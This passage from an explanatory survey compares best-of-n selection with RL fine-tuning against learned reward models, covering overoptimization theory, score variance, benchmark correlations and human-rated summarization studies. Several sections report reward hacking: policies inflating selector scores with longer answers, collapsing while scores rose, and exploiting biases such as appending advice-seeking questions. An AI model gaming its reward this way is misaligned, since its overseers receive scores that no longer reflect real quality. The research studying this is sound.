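Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K and other question sets with checkable answers. They generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and drew smaller pools from them. With OASST, the weakest of their four selectors, best-of-n overoptimized, as it did for Schweisthal and colleagues on the same problems. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose steadily with n, and the selector's average score for the answers it chose levelled off.

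The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples. The margins of error are about one point.

| Selector | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

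InferenceTimePessimism clearly helps with the worst selector and makes little difference with the two best. The comparison favours it, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A developer who could tune β could also have tuned n, and with OASST would have stopped well before 8,192 samples. Sriraman and Block point out that in these experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the more complicated InferenceTimePessimism or needed fewer samples.

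Huang and colleagues expected a small difference on these tasks because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal for such tasks. They suggest the gap might be larger if the judge graded whole proofs instead of final answers, but they left that test for later work.

### A more favourable result for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block object to both measures used in this analysis. Squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n. It is also unclear whether a true numerical reward exists at all, since people supply only comparisons. They instead measure the selector by its pairwise error, the share of pairs of base-model completions that it ranks differently from the truth. A pair counts as half an error if only one of the two rankings has a tie. They measure the result by its win rate against the base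 model.

They also replace the coverage coefficient with the excess of the comparator over the base model at a level M:

excess(M) = E[max(0, π*(y)/π_base(y) − M)],

where the average is over the base model's completions. It is the part of the comparator's output that would remain out of reach even if a method could make every completion M times as likely. For a comparator that always gives a completion the base model writes 1% of the time, the excess is 0.5 at M = 50 and zero at M = 100.

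Writing d for the pairwise error, they proved that best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

n · d + excess(n),

apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that any method that only samples and scores has cases in which its shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest value of M · d + excess(M) over all M. The two expressions have the same form, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithm. Even with a perfect selector, no method could get by with substantially fewer samples.

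The first term still grows with n, so best-of-n overoptimizes. In the opening example, d is about 0.002, so the term is 0.06 at n = 31. By n = 500 it reaches 1, which is the largest possible difference in win rate, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

### Why the two results do not contradict each other

Suppose one completion in 1,000 is worth 100 points, everything else is worth between 0 and 1, and the selector mistakenly gives the valuable completion a score of 0. Compared with a model that always writes the valuable completion, best-of-n loses about 99 points of average reward. Its win rate against the base model is only slightly lower, because the completions it usually selects beat nearly all of the base model's output. Huang and colleagues' hardest cases depend on large differences in reward among rare completions, and Sriraman and Block explain that such differences hardly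 affect the win rate.

One measure of selector error can be large while the other is small. If a selector ranks everything correctly but exaggerates the scores, its pairwise error is zero but its squared error can be arbitrarily large. When most completions are almost equally good, small random errors scramble the order of many pairs while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block proved that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average reward. For right-or-wrong answers, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in both analyses.

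Sriraman and Block describe the earlier negative result as an artifact of its assumptions. That seems fair for chat replies, where developers usually measure win rates. It is less convincing where a rare answer could do serious harm, because win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is.

### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block also offer a variant of best-of-n that does not get worse as n grows. It draws n completions, keeps the top n/M by score, and returns one of them at random. With 1,000 samples and M = 20, it picks from the top 50. If n equals M, it keeps only the top completion, as ordinary best-of-n does. As n grows with M fixed, the output approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the base model's completions, the same distribution that rewind-and-repeat produces.

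In that limit, no completion is more than M times as likely as under the base model. The win-rate shortfall is therefore at most a constant times M · d + excess(M) + 1/n, and only the last term depends on n. In the opening example with M = 20, the worthless completion makes up 2% of the top group however large the pool is. The average true quality approaches 0.956, slightly better than ordinary best-of-n's peak of 0.939.

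Sriraman and Block proved that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than this variant on win rate, even with the best β. Their method still requires the developer to choose M, which is no easier than choosing n, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers don't need the guarantee for large n. The guarantee also weakens if the opponent is a model other than the base model. If the opponent makes some completions up to L times as likely as the base model does, the main error terms grow by a factor of L.

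### Why an accurate selector can be a slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a selector needs different properties for best-of-n than for RL fine-tuning. For best-of-n, a selector that ranks every completion correctly is always optimal, because it picks the best completion from every pool. For RL fine-tuning, how far apart the scores are also matters.

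The reason is the way reinforcement learning changes the model. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable weight for each reply, and there is no KL penalty. Each small step of training then changes a reply's weight in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average r),

where π(y) is the reply's current probability. If the replies that the model usually writes all have nearly the same score, the second factor is close to zero for all of them and the model barely changes. Razin and colleagues measure this with the score variance, the variance of the selector's scores over the model's own completions to a prompt.

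The table compares three selectors on the four replies from the earlier worked example, which have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. We assign these replies true qualities of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The second selector ranks them perfectly but uses most of its 0-to-1 scale for gibberish that the base model almost never writes. The last column shows how fast true quality rises at the start of RL training, relative to the rate with the first selector.

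| Selector | Scores of the four replies | Pairs in the right order | Score variance | True quality, best-of-4 | Initial speed of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, spread out | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Accurate, bunched | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.00008 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Crude | 0, 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 3 of 6 | 0.228 | 0.38 | 1.8 |

Best-of-4 works equally well with either accurate selector, but in RL, the bunched scores make the first steps 33 times less effective. The crude selector is right only about the first reply, which it scores low, and it ranks the other three in reverse. This makes it a poor choice for best-of-4, but it gives RL the fastest start because it strongly penalizes the first reply, which the model writes half the time. With enough training, though, the crude selector would lead the model to settle on the second reply, which has a quality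 of 0.33, while either accurate selector would lead it to the best one.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time RL needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the score variance raised to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. They also proved that RL with a perfectly accurate selector can be arbitrarily slower than RL with one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the second selector singles out one good completion. Because the variance depends on what the model usually writes, a selector that works well for one base model can be nearly useless for another.

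Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not fix the problem, because training estimates the direction of improvement from a limited number of samples, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

### Testing the effect of score variance

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with five selectors trained on different data. They used a stronger selector, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They also built a sixth selector by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which made it perfectly accurate but gave it a low variance of 0.11. The other five had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked pairs of the model's own completions correctly 59% to 66% of the time. The sixth selector raised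 true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect selector worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, true quality under the imperfect selectors levelled off sooner and in some cases could fall.

After one pass, the correlation between score variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation, 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, −0.28 on the model's own completions and −0.51 on completions from other models. These figures come from a handful of selectors, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they aren't evidence that accuracy is generally harmful. The accurate selectors also typically moved the model less from its starting point to reach the same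 true quality.

The accuracy figures also show that the win-rate bounds are loose in practice. A selector that ranks 66% of pairs correctly has a pairwise error of 0.34, so n · d exceeds 1 at n = 3. Best-of-n often helps at much larger n, presumably because many of the selector's mistakes involve completions of similar quality. The bounds describe how errors can accumulate, but they can't be used to predict the n at which a particular selector will fail.

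In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four publicly available selectors to train several Pythia and Llama models. The best selector differed from model to model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest score variance for every model and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for that rise to reflect better true quality.

### Errors that RL ignores

Rare, overrated completions are the main danger for best-of-n at large n, but they can have little effect on RL. Shang, Strauss and colleagues proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that if two sets of scores differ only on completions that the starting model rarely writes, training on either leads to nearly the same model. Each completion's influence on a training step is proportional to its probability, so a very unlikely one has almost no influence, even if its score is far too high.

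The theorem guarantees this protection only if the completions become exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. The proof also assumes a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients.

Shang and colleagues found that some errors can help. If the model often writes a mediocre completion and rarely writes an excellent one, RL with accurate scores can make it favor the mediocre one for a long time. A selector that wrongly gives the mediocre completion a low score avoids this delay. The researchers used these results to develop versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it would harm RL. These versions usually predicted RL results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

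### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Developers often choose a selector by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with completions that the selector has to rank. The evidence for this practice is fairly encouraging for best-of-n, but worse for RL. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that selectors with higher scores on its own test also gave larger gains in best-of-n on code and maths. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top selectors, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the quality of the model after RL.

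In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both best-of-n sampling and fine-tuning with a harder successor to RewardBench. The new benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and previously unpublished. For most prompts, the selector has to pick the one correct completion out of four. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 selectors on seven sets of tasks, including maths, code and factual questions. The correlation between a selector's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

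The correlation is strong partly because of how the test was designed. The 113 selectors ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among selectors of similar quality. Malik and colleagues also used a weaker language model, Tülu 3 8B with only supervised fine-tuning, because stronger models answered too many of the questions correctly for the choice of selector to matter much. Also, 16 samples may be too few to expose rare errors.

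They then used 17 selectors to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks in this test. The table shows five of the selectors. Its last two columns use different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Selector's starting model and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, matching data plus extra | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
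| Tülu, matching data, poor training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu, flipped preference labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu, data from different prompts | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, matching data plus extra | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Very bad selectors gave bad results in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. But the nine reasonable selectors that started from a Tülu model and used matching prompts all gave PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The Llama-based selector in the last row had the highest benchmark score and the best best-of-16 result of all 17, yet PPO with it barely improved the model.

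Without the three deliberately bad selectors, benchmark score in Malik and colleagues' results has a correlation of about 0.65 with the best-of-16 result and about −0.72 with the PPO result. The negative correlation mostly reflects the Llama-based selectors, which scored well on the benchmark but did badly in PPO. Among the nine matched selectors, the correlation with the PPO result is only about −0.26, and the differences in their PPO results are too small to mean much. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks.

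### Matching the selector to the model

Malik and colleagues conclude that for RL, the selector should come from the same lineage as the model it trains. The mismatch in their experiment was not very large, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model. The same Llama-based selectors worked very well when they chose among the Tülu model's completions in best-of-16, so they could judge its output.

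The reason PPO failed is less clear. In a separate test with 977 prompts and completions from eight models, Malik and colleagues found that selectors slightly favoured text from the model they started from. Razin and colleagues' theory suggests another possible cause, that the selector's scores varied little across the Tülu model's completions. The PPO comparison does not isolate either explanation. PPO can also keep moving the model towards text that the selector has never learned to judge, whereas best-of-16 chooses among samples from the unchanged base model.

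Later studies have also found that a selector's benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict how well it works in RL. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained selectors with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each one to fine-tune the same model. A higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Training with the 7-billion-parameter selector tended to raise its scores by making the answers longer, while training with the largest one kept their length much more stable and gave the best ArenaHard results. In *R-Align* (2026), two selectors that write out their reasoning before judging had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B model, the selector's scores rose steadily in both runs, but the model's actual performance collapsed in one.

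*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared best-of-n sampling with PPO fine-tuning, using a larger selector as the judge. Three of its baseline selectors performed about equally well in best-of-n, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking in PPO. A selector that does well in best-of-n may therefore still be unsafe to train against.

A benchmark can be more informative if it tests the kind of judgment the selector will have to make. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of generally good answers that differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs. The best selector they tested reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest category. They report that their benchmark predicts both best-of-n and PPO results on personalised questions better than earlier benchmarks do.

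Malik and colleagues advise that, for best-of-n, a developer can reasonably use a selector that scores high on a benchmark without retraining it. For RL, they recommend using that selector's recipe to train a new one from the developer's own model.

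## Is choosing easier to learn than writing?

Training a new selector uses data that a developer could instead use to train the language model itself, either through supervised fine-tuning on good answers or directly on human comparisons through DPO. Training a selector first makes sense only if a model learns more from the same data about judging answers than about writing them.

### School mathematics

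An early test came from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They created GSM8K, whose 7,500 training problems come with worked solutions. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the solutions and had them answer each test problem once. The alternative added a selector:

1. Fine-tune a model on the solutions for only two passes, so that its answers stay varied.
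2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark.
4. Answer each test problem by best-of-100, with the verifier as the selector.

With a small training set, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorised correct answers before it learned what correct reasoning looks like. As the training set grew, the verifier outperformed fine-tuning, and this took fewer problems at 175 billion parameters than at 6 billion. On the full set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain equivalent to using a model about 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then fell, an early example of overoptimization.

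This verifier judged correctness rather than preference. Once the answers were known, labeling solutions for its training took almost no effort, but solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning were also labeled correct. The verifier method also used more resources than the baseline. It trained the verifier on 750,000 labeled solutions and drew 100 samples per answer, while the baseline drew one. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure worked better, but not that judging is easier to learn than writing. A large writer with a small verifier also did much better than a small writer with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics.

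### A model with bit strings

In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) worked out when each method should do better in a simplified setting. Prompts and replies are strings of 0s and 1s. A predictor reads a string and outputs the next bit, so applying it T times produces a T-bit reply. The developer has a class of predictors, representing all the models that training could produce. An unknown target predictor defines the correct replies. In one version the whole reply has to match the target's, and in the other only the last bit does, as when a grader checks just the final answer to a maths problem.

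Fine-tuning takes examples of good replies and picks the predictor that makes the fewest next-bit errors on them. Best-of-n takes the same number of base-model replies, each marked right or wrong. It picks the predictor whose own replies best explain the marks, then uses that predictor to choose among new samples. The analysis assumes that the base model's chance of a correct reply is at least some fixed minimum on every prompt.

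| Situation | Examples fine-tuning needs | Examples best-of-n needs |
|---|---|---|
| The class contains the target, and the training replies are perfect | Grows with log T | Can grow with T if only the last bit counts, or with log T if the whole reply counts |
| The class does not contain the target | Can fail with any number | Approaches an accuracy set by the best selector in the class |
| The finite class contains the target, but the training replies have errors before the last bit | Can grow at least in proportion to T | Does not depend on T |

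In the first case, fine-tuning has the advantage because each training reply shows every intermediate bit. When only the last bit counts, a mark gives much less information, and the set of possible marking rules can be T times as complex as the set of predictors. Somerstep and colleagues measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. If the predictors have VC dimension 10 and replies are 1,000 bits long, best-of-n can still fail with almost 5,000 marked replies, however many samples it draws. They prove only an error rate of at least 1/256 with probability at least 1/16, so the result matters mainly for how the amount of data needed grows.

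Fine-tuning can fail in the second case because of teacher forcing. During training, the model predicts each bit from the correct bits before it, but in use it has to continue from its own output. An early mistake can leave it with a string unlike anything it was trained on. Somerstep and colleagues construct a class of two predictors, one that always gets the last bit right and one that always gets it wrong, and show that fine-tuning always picks the second. The training objective also gives every bit equal weight, even though only the last one counts.

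Best-of-n avoids both problems because its marks apply to complete replies. Suppose the base model is right half the time, and the best selector in the class misjudges 1% of the base model's replies. With six samples, best-of-n can fail only if all six are wrong (a 1.6% chance) or the selector misjudges at least one (at most a 6% chance), so it is right at least 92% of the time. The guarantee is weak if every selector in the class is poor.

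In the third case, the training replies end correctly but contain mistakes along the way. The target still makes fewer next-bit errors on them than any other predictor, but the difference may be little more than half an error per reply, and random errors in a long reply can hide it. The marks used for best-of-n contain no such noise. Somerstep and colleagues' guarantee for fine-tuning in this case requires a number of examples proportional to T², but fewer may be enough, so the true rate is still unknown.

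They suggest that Cobbe and colleagues' result may be a case where even the 175-billion-parameter model could not fit the training solutions perfectly. If so, fine-tuning should improve relative to best-of-n as models become more expressive, especially on tasks with long answers. This is a conjecture, since their analysis allows only one marked reply per prompt, while Cobbe and colleagues used 100. Counting a full worked solution and a right-or-wrong mark as one example each also ignores their different collection costs.

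### Why a selector should add nothing

The case for a selector looks weak when both routes start from the same human comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a selector can contain no information about human preferences beyond what is in the comparisons and the pretrained model. Training the selector can lose some of that information but cannot add any. Sampling and scoring new completions adds no human judgments either.

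They also proved that under ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same model. Suppose the base model writes completions A and B equally often, and people prefer A 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score ln 4 higher than B's, and ideal RL with β = 1 then makes A four times as probable as B. Direct training finds the probability ratio that best predicts the same choices, which is also four. The proof assumes that the selector and the language model can represent the same scoring functions and that training finds the exact optimum. With a KL penalty, it also assumes that training could produce the ideal model.

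In practice, comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers have usually favoured training a selector first and then using it on fresh samples.

### A controlled comparison on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tried to remove every other difference between the two routes. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The direct route was ordinary DPO. For the other route, they trained a selector on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. They then drew 25 summaries per post from the language model, paired the selector's highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained on these new pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. This is simpler than PPO, but only the training pairs differed between the routes.

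The table shows win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. It comes from the version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to a 2026 conference.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| With selector, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
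| With selector, from the directly trained model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The selector route won by about six points with the same number of training steps. Without any new human data, it could also improve a model that had already trained directly on the comparisons. To check that the gain did not come from GPT-4o's preferences, Swamy and colleagues measured how well the models fit the human comparisons, with a KL penalty, and the selector route still did better. In the 2025 version, they reported a larger gap of 10 to 12 points, which stayed roughly constant as they reduced the comparison data.

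### Explanations that did not hold up

Swamy and colleagues argue that it is unclear what fresh samples could add in themselves, because the selector labels them using only what it learned from the old comparisons. They accept that fresh samples help partly by keeping the model close to the base model in places that the comparisons cover poorly, but both routes in their experiment used the same penalty. Earlier studies had also found that adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

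Even redundant examples might make training easier, just as extra filled-in squares make it easier to solve a sudoku that already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts with selector labels. The win rate rose by only about half a point, to 56.6% for the smaller model and 61.2% for the larger one.

Another possibility was that selectors make better use of comparisons drawn from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from a single model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. The selector route still raised the directly trained model from 56.8% to 65.2%. But it reached only 58.8% when it started from the supervised model. The test is therefore less decisive than the larger gain suggests, since the selector route's lead over direct training in the matched comparison was two points instead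 of six.

It is still possible that selectors generalize better. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter selector had a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for DPO's implicit score, which is based on how much training has raised a completion's probability. The selector was also better at best-of-n when given enough samples. But both started from the same model and learned from the same data, so these results don't explain why the selector would learn more.

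### Judging as the simpler task

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging well is simpler to learn than writing well. Judging requires recognising the qualities of a finished summary, whereas writing requires choosing every token well, allowing for everything that could follow it. DPO has the same difficulty because it computes its score from token probabilities, and the ideal probability of each token depends on the value of all its possible continuations.

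Neural networks often learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. On this account, the selector learns a fairly simple scoring rule and the next stage searches only for a model that is ideal under that rule, while direct training has to search among all possible models. In the version published in 2026, Swamy and colleagues conclude that training with a selector should therefore need less data, though they expect this advantage to disappear with unlimited comparisons.

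Best-of-n experiments suggest that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A selector much smaller than a 6.9-billion-parameter writer chose among its summaries almost as well as a selector the same size as the writer. Selectors much larger than a 1.4-billion-parameter writer brought no clear improvement, but making the writer larger did help.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that using a trained selector would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this on two such tasks.

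- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, writing requires little planning. Direct training won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round with the selector won 23.2%.
- **Matching a hidden summary.** They replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference a summary reproduces in order. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and could then simply write it out. The directly trained model scored 0.354, and the selector round brought it to 0.352. A second pass of direct training reached 0.358.

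Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve the text. In the ROUGE-L test, the selector had no access to the reference, so its labels may have been poor. The experiments make the proposed explanation more plausible, but they do not isolate the difficulty of judging as the cause.

### Learning to judge without learning to write

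Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They proved that DPO's implicit score can separate correct answers from incorrect ones without the model becoming much better at writing correct answers. The score is β times the log of the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability. Training can put every correct answer at least β points above every incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by no more than e, or about 2.7. A model that used to write a correct answer once in a billion tries could therefore learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one while still writing fewer than three correct answers in a billion tries.

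One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is hard in general. A model trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect routes ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly by its implicit score, but it could not write any correct routes. A separate selector, also trained on such pairs, ranked 98.0% correctly.

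Razin and colleagues think implicit scores usually do worse because they depend too much on exact wording. Raising the score of one answer may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In their experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate selectors were more robust to paraphrases and translations. But on maths and code, after training on general chat data, the implicit scores did as well or better.

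If they are right, DPO's weaker results on held-out summaries are not evidence that DPO has to learn the harder task of writing. But the proof does not show that direct training produces a good writer, and direct training did not produce one in the Hamiltonian test. A selector could not have fixed that model's results either, because the model's coverage of correct routes was too poor.

### When the selector is the weak link

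The equivalence proof assumes that both models are expressive enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) drops that assumption. With unlimited data, if the selector can represent people's preferences but the language model cannot represent the ideal writer, the selector route is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better. If the language model is adequate but the selector is not, DPO is at least as good as the selector route. If both fall short, either method can do better.

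Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model confirmed the first two predictions. Freezing half of the model's layers during training favoured the selector route, as long as the selector was perfect. Using a selector with most of its layers frozen favoured DPO.

Shi and colleagues also found a case where the selector route needs less data even though both models are expressive enough. In a two-token task, the true score depends on only k of d features. Selector training can use this sparsity, so its error is roughly k · log d divided by the number of comparisons, while DPO's is at least proportional to d. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k · log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d, ignoring constants. DPO loses the simple structure because its token probabilities mix the score with the base model's expected continuations. The proof of this advantage relies on a selector-training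 method that requires a lot of computation. The guarantee for a method that requires less is too weak to prove the same advantage. In small experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary selector training beat DPO's implicit score as data became scarcer.

### Larger models and harder judgments

Most of these experiments used small models, and the gap may change with model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code and compared DPO on a fixed dataset with RL on fresh output. RL's advantage in best-of-n fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion. This evidence is indirect because the models were learning to judge rather than write, but it suggests that results from small models may exaggerate the gap.

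Judging can also be hard to learn. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that check reasoning one step at a time. Such a judge can greatly help a weak writer. If each step has a 10% chance of being right, a 20-step solution is almost never correct throughout, but with a perfect judge the writer needs only about 200 attempts at single steps, provided that every correct step leaves a way to finish. But learning a judge that never accepts a wrong step can take a number of examples proportional to the number of possible judges, which could mean about a million examples for a million possible judges. Learning a judge that is right most of the time takes a number proportional to the VC dimension, which is at most 19 for a million possible judges. The paper therefore allows the judge a limited number of mistakes and shows that it can still make a weak writer much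 more reliable.

A model may not be able to judge well enough to teach itself. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to evaluate its own responses. The training had limited success, and using the trained judge as a selector did not improve the writer. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the writer, a stricter requirement than Swamy and colleagues found for summaries. Even judges built on a 32-billion-parameter model, which learned to judge other models' answers accurately, improved the small model's writing only if they had trained on that model's answers.

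## Experiments in which people judged the results

Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their summaries. The best-known comparisons of best-of-n with RL fine-tuning that used paid human raters date from 2020 to 2022. They tested GPT-3-generation models, which wrote much weaker answers than current models do, so the gains may differ in size for current models. The studies still matter because they directly measured human preference, which a selector is supposed to predict.

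### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues worked with 123,169 Reddit posts, each summarized by its author. They first fine-tuned models to imitate these summaries. Hired labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post. Before reading the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss once the reader knows the story. The labeler then used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were.

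The researchers repeatedly collected a large batch of comparisons, then trained new selectors on everything collected so far. The batches included summaries written by humans, the imitation models, best-of-n and earlier RL models. For each selector, they trained 3 to 10 copies with different random starting points and kept the most accurate one. The larger of the two final selectors, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with individual labelers about as often as the labelers agreed with one another.

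In the main test, labelers compared summaries from models fine-tuned with PPO to human-written ones. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model's about 70% of the time. Labelers also graded summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of the larger PPO model's summaries, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of the human-written ones.

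Some of this gain came from the RL models writing longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer within the 48-token limit. Adjusting for length lowered the RL models' win rates by about five percentage points. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the RL model's lead over the supervised model.

A win over a human-written summary also means little if the summary is poor. When the same labelers judged summaries of news articles, they preferred the article's first three sentences to the summary published with it. The researchers looked at 20 cases where this preference was strong. In 13 of them the published summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article.

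The study had no baseline in which labelers spent the same number of hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate, because this would have cost too much. It therefore can't show whether comparisons were the best use of the labelers' time.

### More optimization, then worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues found overoptimization in a series of PPO models trained against an earlier selector with 1.3 billion parameters. They varied the KL penalty and had labelers compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the labelers' preference for the models' summaries first rose less than the selector's scores predicted and then declined. One model ended up 250 nats from the supervised model.

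Tests of the final selectors revealed weaknesses that this kind of training could exploit. Labelers edited some summaries to improve them, and other people compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger selector picked it only 63% of the time. The smaller selector favored summaries that asked for advice. Even on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers aren't looking for advice, 66% of the time it picked the summary with "What should I do?" added at the end. This bias may come from the dataset, because about two-thirds of it was relationship posts, and the question would suit many of them.

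The researchers also used the overoptimized models to improve the selector. The final selectors' training data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from two of the more strongly optimized models. The final RL models were 14 and 18 nats from their supervised starting points, further than the 10 nats that Hilton and Gao gave as typical. Labelers still preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones, though quality may already have passed its peak at that distance.

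### Best-of-n against RL on the same task

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n on the smaller supervised model, with n as high as 2,048. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average selector score, labelers judged their summaries about equally good. PPO had to move further from the supervised model to reach that score. The paper gives no figures for this result.

The selectors' training data contain 2,485 direct comparisons between best-of-n and PPO summaries. In 1,186 of these, both methods started from the same supervised model and used the same selector:

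| Best-of-n | KL, nats | Opposing PPO model's KL, nats | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 752 |
| n = 64 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 218 |
| n = 512 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 216 |

The paper does not report which method won these comparisons. If quality was similar at equal scores, the selector's errors did about the same harm under both methods, at least over the range of scores that both could reach.

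### Answering questions with a web browser

*WebGPT* found a clearer difference. To answer questions from a Reddit forum, its model searched the web, followed links, quoted passages and then wrote an answer with references. It first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. The team then trained selectors on about 16,000 comparisons between answers and kept another 5,500 for evaluation.

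Labelers compared two answers at a time. For each answer, they rated how trustworthy its sources were and marked which claims the sources supported. They then gave an overall verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes. The labelers were contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree.

With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred best-of-64 to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred the RL model to the imitation model 58% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, best-of-64 would beat the RL model in about 61% of direct comparisons. People also preferred best-of-64 to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Best-of-n sampling from the RL model did little better than best-of-n sampling from the imitation model.

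The team suggested several reasons why selection beat RL:

- Best-of-64 used far more computation per answer.
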